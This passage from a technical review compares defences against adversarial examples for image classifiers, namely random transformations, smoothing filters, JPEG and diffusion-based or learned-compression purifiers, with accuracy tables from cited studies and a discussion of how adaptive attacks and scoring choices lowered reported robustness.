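Sitawarin and colleagues compared the tuned defence with two adversarially trained networks, one trained against PGD in the standard way and the other with TRADES, which explicitly balances clean and robust accuracy. All figures are percentages, with a perturbation limit of 16/255 for Imagenette and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
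|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4 | 0.0 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| Training against PGD | 78.3 | 37.1 | 81.9 | 45.3 |
| TRADES | 87.4 | 33.2 | 81.3 | 46.9 |
| Tuned random defence | 89.0 | 6.3 | 81.1 | 29.9 |
| Tuned random defence with adversarial training | 88.8 | 8.7 | 80.7 | 41.3 |

On CIFAR-10, both adversarially trained networks are more accurate than the random defence under attack and slightly more accurate on clean images. On Imagenette, the random defence is 1.6 points more accurate than TRADES on clean images but 27 points less accurate under attack, so TRADES has higher overall accuracy once about 6% of inputs are attacks. The random defence also needs 20 passes per image instead of one.

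On CIFAR-10, combining the random defence with adversarial training was less robust than adversarial training alone. On Imagenette, the combination was only slightly more robust than the random defence alone, probably because the team could run only 50 attack steps during training, far too few to find the perturbations that later beat it.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, a public collection and ranking of robust models. At a budget of 4/255, PGD with full access succeeded on 14% to 42% of the images the classifiers had got right. At 16/255, it succeeded on 63% to 95%, so adversarial training also fails on most images when the attacker can make large enough changes.

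### Adaptive attacks on smoothing filters

Wang and colleagues also tested three simple filters in front of an ordinary ResNet50 at 4/255: a five-by-five mean filter, a Gaussian blur with a little random noise, and JPEG compression at quality 20. The table shows each attack's success rate, in per cent, depending on which system the attacker had targeted.

| Defence in use | Bare classifier targeted | Mean filter targeted | Gaussian blur targeted |
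|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 51.4 | 72.4 |
| Mean filter | 31.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Gaussian blur | 32.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| JPEG | 19.4 | 35.8 | 39.4 |

Against each of the three filters, a fixed attack succeeds on about a third of the images or fewer, so all three look useful. When the attacker computes gradients through either smoothing filter, the attack always succeeds against that filter and almost always against the other. Choosing at random between these two filters would therefore add almost no protection.

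JPEG compression resists attacks aimed at the smoothing filters, but those attacks don't test it against an attacker who knows it is being used. In the same study, an attack aimed at a different defence, a small image-generating model that cleans its input, beat JPEG on 82.2% of images.

Wang and colleagues found that the mean filter, Gaussian blur and JPEG all leave a clean image almost unchanged, and they argue that the identity is therefore a reasonable stand-in for these operations when computing gradients. For a mean filter, the exact gradient is a blurred copy of the gradient at the classifier's input, except at the image's edges, while the identity uses the unblurred gradient. The two are almost the same if the gradient varies slowly across the image. If it varies randomly from pixel to pixel, their cosine similarity is about 1/3 for a three-by-three filter, so the unblurred gradient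 still gives the attacker a useful direction.

Approximating the transformation's gradient with the identity can fail even against a simple average. In the four-pixel example, this gives the same perturbation as the fixed attack, and averaging cancels it. A real network's gradient changes with the image, which can help the attack recover, but using the exact gradient avoids the problem.

Sitawarin and colleagues tested random defences that used only one family of operations. With the blur family (mean, Gaussian, median and motion blur), clean accuracy was 97.3% but fell to 0% under an improved attack with 200 steps at 16/255. Accuracy under the same attack was 8.4% with noise, 3.6% with lossy compression and 0.8% with geometric changes, and the team expects these figures to reach zero with more steps. The smoothing filters that did best against fixed attacks in the 2024 ranking thus gave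 no measurable protection against this attack.

Neither team tested the triples that Liu and colleagues recommend based on results against fixed attacks. The results for individual filters make it likely that an adaptive attack would beat the all-smoothing triples, but they are weaker evidence about the triples that include random rescaling.

An adaptive test of the triples would need few approximations. Sitawarin and colleagues had exact gradients for the mean filter, the median filter and random cropping with resizing, and noted that Chambolle denoising can be written in differentiable form. The usual form of the Wiener filter also has a gradient almost everywhere.

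Since the triples serve as a detector, the attack must make the classifier give the same wrong label before and after the transformation. For a wrong label t, the attacker can minimise

L(f(x′), t) + L(f(T(x′)), t)

where f is the classifier, T is the triple and L is the loss for label t. Wang and colleagues' attack on the Gaussian blur suggests that this is feasible, because it also fooled the bare classifier on 72.4% of images without trying to. Some of those images may have received two different wrong labels, which the detector would flag, so a direct attack on both predictions is needed to measure how often evasion succeeds.

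## Using one learned purifier in place of many simple operations

A preprocessing defence can use a single strong operation learned by a neural network. This network, called a purifier, rebuilds each image from what it has learned about ordinary photographs, and the classifier receives only the rebuilt version. Most research on purifiers uses diffusion models.

### Adding noise and taking it away

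A diffusion model learns by predicting the random noise that a program has added to photographs. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned such a model into a defence called DiffPure, which works with an existing classifier:

1. Choose a noise level t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (nothing but noise).
2. Scale the image x down slightly and add Gaussian noise ε, giving √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε. The number α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises.
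3. Use the diffusion model to estimate the noise in the image, remove a small part of it, and add a little fresh noise.
4. Repeat step 3 until no noise is left.
5. Classify the result.

Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1 for CIFAR-10. With the usual noise schedule, this adds noise with a standard deviation of about 43/255 relative to the image, five times an attack budget of 8/255.

Two theorems support the method. The first is that clean and attacked images become statistically more alike as noise increases. The second is that the distance between the purified image and the clean original is at most the length of the attacker's perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise. This bound explains why too much noise does harm. But it is smallest when there is no noise, so it can't show that purification brings an attacked image closer to the original.

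### Noise level as intensity, denoising steps as chain length

The noise level is the purifier's equivalent of transformation intensity. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, varied it from 30 to 300 steps on a scale of 1,000, where 100 steps correspond to a t* of 0.1. Clean accuracy fell throughout, while robust accuracy rose until about 200 steps and then fell. In *ADBM* (2024), at an attack budget of 8/255, going from 100 steps to 150 lowered DiffPure's clean accuracy from 92.4% to 87.9% and raised its robust accuracy from 42.2% to 49.0%. By the earlier formula, that change raises overall accuracy only if more than about 40% of inputs are attacks.

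The number of denoising steps is similar to the length of a chain of simple operations. In Lee and Kim's tests, removing the same noise in more, smaller steps made the defence more robust. But each step is another pass through a large network, so it takes far longer than an extra filter. On a V100 GPU, classifying one CIFAR-10 image took 0.055 seconds without DiffPure, 5.1 seconds with DiffPure at t* = 0.05, and 10.6 seconds at t* = 0.1.

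A designer can also repeat the cycle of adding and removing noise. Lee and Kim found that more cycles raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. Their defence uses eight cycles, four with little noise followed by four with more, and combines ten separate runs. This takes 4,700 denoising steps per image on CIFAR-10.

### How DiffPure's measured robustness fell

DiffPure originally looked more robust than the best adversarially trained networks that used no extra data. Later tests measured lower accuracy because they improved the attack's gradients and changed how they scored a random defence. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) did both. All results in the table are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-70-16 classifier, and every attack except the last had a budget of 8/255.

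| Tester | Attack | An image counts as correct if | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | One purified copy is right | 71.3% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack, surrogate gradients | One purified copy is right | 66.1% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients | One purified copy is right | 51.1% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, exact gradients | The majority of 10 copies is right | 39.5% |
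| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, exact gradients | All 10 copies are right | 17.2% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Low-frequency attack | The majority of 128 copies is right | 3.1% |

Gradients through the purifier are hard to compute because an ordinary calculation keeps every denoising step in memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards through the process but can build up numerical errors. Lee and Kim's surrogate method removes the same noise in fewer, larger steps, so the whole calculation fits in memory. When PGD and EOT were used to attack a smaller classifier, switching from adjoint to surrogate gradients lowered accuracy from 74.4% to 46.8%.

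A program can compute exact gradients by recomputing each step when it needs it. Liu and colleagues did this in their 2024 study of randomness in diffusion purifiers, and also found DiffPure weaker than first reported. Kassis and colleagues found errors in earlier programs of this kind. In some, rounding made the diffusion model run at slightly different noise levels in the forward and backward passes.

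The scoring matters as much as the gradients. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) object in *DiffHammer* to judging an attack by one purified copy, because attackers may resubmit an image. Kassis and colleagues therefore checked ten copies at every attack step and, for the 17.2% figure, stopped at the first error. This test is severe because it gives the attacker up to 1,000 chances over 100 steps. It suits a system that allows unlimited attempts, while the 39.5% figure is fairer to a system that takes a vote. Both figures come from 256 images, so the 39.5% has a standard error of about three percentage points.

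### Purifiers that stay close to the input

Some purifiers use guidance, which pulls the rebuilt image towards the input during denoising to preserve the input's content. If the input is an adversarial example, guidance also pulls the image towards the adversarial perturbation. Lee and Kim tested GDMP, a guided purifier, on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Guidance | Clean accuracy | BPDA attack | PGD with EOT |
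|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| Squared pixel differences | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| Structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

The three versions look equally robust under the BPDA attack, which does not use the purifier's gradients. A designer who relied on this attack would choose the structural similarity version for its clean accuracy, even though it is the weakest defence of the three.

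MimicDiffusion starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its developers reported 92.7% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues found that the original test had missed the gradients that run through the guidance. When they included those gradients, a majority vote over 128 purified copies was right on 25.8% of images, and all 128 copies were right on only 2.7%.

### Attacks outside the pixel budget

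The low-frequency attack in the last row of the DiffPure table learns a separate smoothing filter for each pixel. It changes neighbouring pixels together, so the change varies smoothly across the picture and the noise DiffPure adds hides less of it. The attack keeps the image within 0.05 of the original on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look. Because it doesn't limit the change to each pixel, the 3.1% in that row doesn't mean that DiffPure fails this badly under a per-pixel limit of 8/255.

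On ImageNet, none of three classifiers behind DiffPure produced a correct vote under the same attack. An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure did no better on CIFAR-10, at 0.8%. *TARO* (2026) also used the attack on CIFAR-10 and found 0.0% accuracy both for a newer version of DiffPure and for a purifier that removes all the noise in one step. It reports that its own purifier was substantially more robust. Because the newer DiffPure uses many steps and also fell to zero, this test can't show whether using only one step weakens a purifier.

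### What remains when the attacker knows the draws

The fixed-seed test by Liu and Wei showed that DiffPure keeps some of its protection even when the attacker knows its random draws. They also found that purification moved attacked images further from the clean originals, increasing the average distance from 1.08 to 3.64 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The remaining protection therefore can't be explained by purification bringing images closer to the originals.

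The purifier protects the classifier by shrinking the difference between the clean and attacked images. With the random draws fixed, it brings slightly different versions of a photograph close together, although some distance from the original. It shrank a cloud of such versions from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24.

The next table shows what fraction of a small random perturbation's length remains after purification, and the accuracy under PGD at 8/255 when the attacker knows the random draws.

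| Noise steps | Length left | Accuracy | Length left, no fresh noise while denoising | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 0.1% | 64% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 30% | 8.6% | 36% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 23% | 23.7% | 28% | 10.9% |
| 150 | 20% | 35.3% | 24% | 15.6% |

Accuracy rises with compression, and one curve fits all the purifiers that Liu and Wei tested. They got even better results by skipping the initial noise and running only the denoising steps. With 100 steps, this reduced the perturbation to 20% of its original length and gave 34.9% accuracy. The main effect of the initial noise may therefore be to make the attack harder to compute. Designers can measure compression without running an attack, so it is a first test of a purifier that takes little computation. But the measurement uses random perturbations, and a purifier may shrink an attacker's chosen perturbation less.

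### Learned compression

Learned image compression is a faster kind of purifier. One network encodes the image in a compact form, which discards detail, and another rebuilds a picture from it. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked several such systems on ImageNet. Versions trained for realism, which fill in the lost detail with plausible texture such as new leaves on a tree, were the hardest to attack. CRDR, whose level of realism is adjustable, gives the clearest comparison. The table shows accuracy under PGD at 4/255.

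| Defence | Clean | 10 attack steps | 400 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRDR, low realism | 46.1% | 16.2% | 7.7% |
| CRDR, high realism | 62.0% | 36.1% | 19.2% |

Räber and colleagues attribute the difference to realistic pictures lacking the compression artefacts that confuse a classifier, and to the invented detail covering the perturbation. The first reason accounts for part of the gap, since high realism also raises clean accuracy by 16 points. But after 400 steps, the realistic version still keeps 31% of its clean accuracy, compared with 17% for the less realistic version.

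Realism explains the differences between systems less well. HiFiC, which was trained for realism, kept 11.8% at 4/255, while ELIC, which was not, kept 16.4%. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the adjustable models are better evidence.

The study also shows that testing a purifier with attacks that use its own gradients can make it look much more robust than it is. The purifier Hyperprior kept 78.8% accuracy against such an attack, but only 1.0% when the attacker used an imitation network. The attack was no less successful when random numbers replaced Hyperprior's gradients, so those gradients carried no useful information. Against BaRT, exact gradients had worked better than imitation networks, so a tester needs to try both.

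Repeated JPEG compression failed for a similar reason. With each image compressed 50 times, accuracy at 8/255 was 67.9% when the attacker computed gradients through all 50 rounds, but 7.1% when the attacker computed them through only one. Räber's team had earlier reported that repeated compression strengthens the defence, but now attributes most of that effect to masked gradients.

### The computing time behind the tests

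Räber and colleagues' study used almost 5,000 GPU hours, more than 2,000 of them on diffusion purifiers. Their successful attack on a nine-step version of Lee and Kim's defence took two days on two A100 GPUs for 64 images. At that rate, attacking all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would take more than eight years on one GPU.

That attack ran 100 PGD steps at 8/255 and left an accuracy of about 20%, after allowing for images the defence got wrong without an attack. This is more than twice the 8.9% that CRDR with high realism kept after the same number of steps, though Räber and colleagues call it only slightly higher. Lee and Kim had tested their defence only with the attack that beat DiffPure, and Räber and colleagues argue that a tailored attack would probably do better. Long running times make tailored attacks rare, so the figures for the slowest purifiers are the least certain.

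### Faster diffusion purifiers

More recently, researchers have tried to use fewer steps without losing robustness. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification*, replace all the noise at each denoising step with a fresh draw. They report robust accuracy more than 20 percentage points above that of earlier methods, with a tenth of the sampling steps. In their tests on CIFAR-10 with PGD and EOT, accuracy rose steadily with the share of fresh noise. This fits Liu and Wei's finding that EOT works poorly against random draws, so the gain may come largely from making the attacker's search harder.

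Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, add much more noise than DiffPure and then steer the image back towards the input. The method works as follows:

1. Add strong noise to the input.
2. Pick a target at a random small distance from the input, neither too close nor too far.
3. At each denoising step, add a little fresh noise and move partly where the diffusion model points and partly towards the target.
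4. Reduce the pull towards the target as the noise falls, and drop it before the end.

The minimum distance should stop the purifier from rebuilding the attacker's perturbation along with the picture, as happened with GDMP. NADD takes 29 steps and 1.08 seconds per ImageNet image on an H100 GPU. On the same hardware, DiffPure takes 100 steps and 4.13 seconds, and Lee and Kim's eight-cycle defence takes 620 steps and 47 seconds.

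NADD's accuracy on ImageNet is 44.2% under AutoAttack at 4/255, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as a record, 2.07 points above the previous best. That previous best appears to be Lee and Kim's 42.2%, measured with PGD and EOT. Against DiffPure on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack left accuracy 15 to 17 points higher than PGD with EOT did, so NADD's two-point lead could disappear under PGD with EOT. Nguyen and colleagues say NADD doesn't rely on obscured gradients, but they also suggest that the extra noise helps by "deceiving white-box attacks". Testing NADD against an attacker who knows its random draws would show how much of its accuracy depends on that deception.

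### Purifiers and simple filters compared

The closest comparison is on ImageNet at 4/255. All the defences in this table protect a ResNet-50, and every attack is a form of PGD that takes the defence into account.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack | Time for the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 71.0% | 0.3% | 400 steps | About 2 ms |
| CRDR, high realism | 62.0% | 19.2% | 400 steps | 15 ms |
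| DiffPure | 71.5% | 38.7% | 20 steps with EOT | 4.1 s |
| Lee and Kim's defence | 70.7% | 42.2% | 20 steps with EOT | 47 s |

The five-by-five mean filter and the Gaussian blur tested earlier at the same budget also fell to 0% when the attacker targeted them. A learned purifier therefore resists these attacks better than any of the three simple operations. DiffPure matches JPEG's clean accuracy but takes about 2,000 times as long. CRDR is far faster than DiffPure, but its clean accuracy is nine points lower than JPEG's.

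The differences in robust accuracy are less certain than they look because the diffusion purifiers were attacked with far fewer steps. Increasing the attack from 10 steps to 400 nearly halved CRDR's accuracy. Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure using exact gradients and up to 100 steps, though with a different classifier, and a vote over eight purified copies of each image classified 29.7% of ImageNet images correctly. The times were measured on different machines, so only the large differences between them are meaningful.

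Liu and colleagues' 2024 ranking reports only detection rates under fixed attacks, so there is no matching figure for a chain of three strong filters. BaRT's 25% comes from Imagenette at 16/255, a different dataset and four times the perturbation budget. The closest comparison is on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the tuned random defence had 81.1% clean accuracy and 29.9% under its strongest attack. DiffPure's majority vote did better, with 91.0% and 39.5%, but the classifiers and attacks differed. The tuned defence needs 20 passes through the classifier, while the vote needs ten full purifications, which would take over 100 seconds on a V100 if they ran one after another.

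The studies that used the low-frequency attack tested purifiers but not chains of filters. Chains of smoothing filters would probably fail against it too, because they are weak against slowly varying changes.

Adversarial training competes with both kinds of defence. Under PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim's defence kept 55.8% accuracy, while an adversarially trained network of the same design kept 66.0%. On ImageNet at 4/255, their defence kept 42.2%, compared with 39.1% for adversarial training.

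Putting a purifier in front of an already robust classifier doesn't add to its robustness. DiffPure lowered the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 from 69.0% to 58.2%. Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of eleven of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, and it lowered both clean and robust accuracy for every one.
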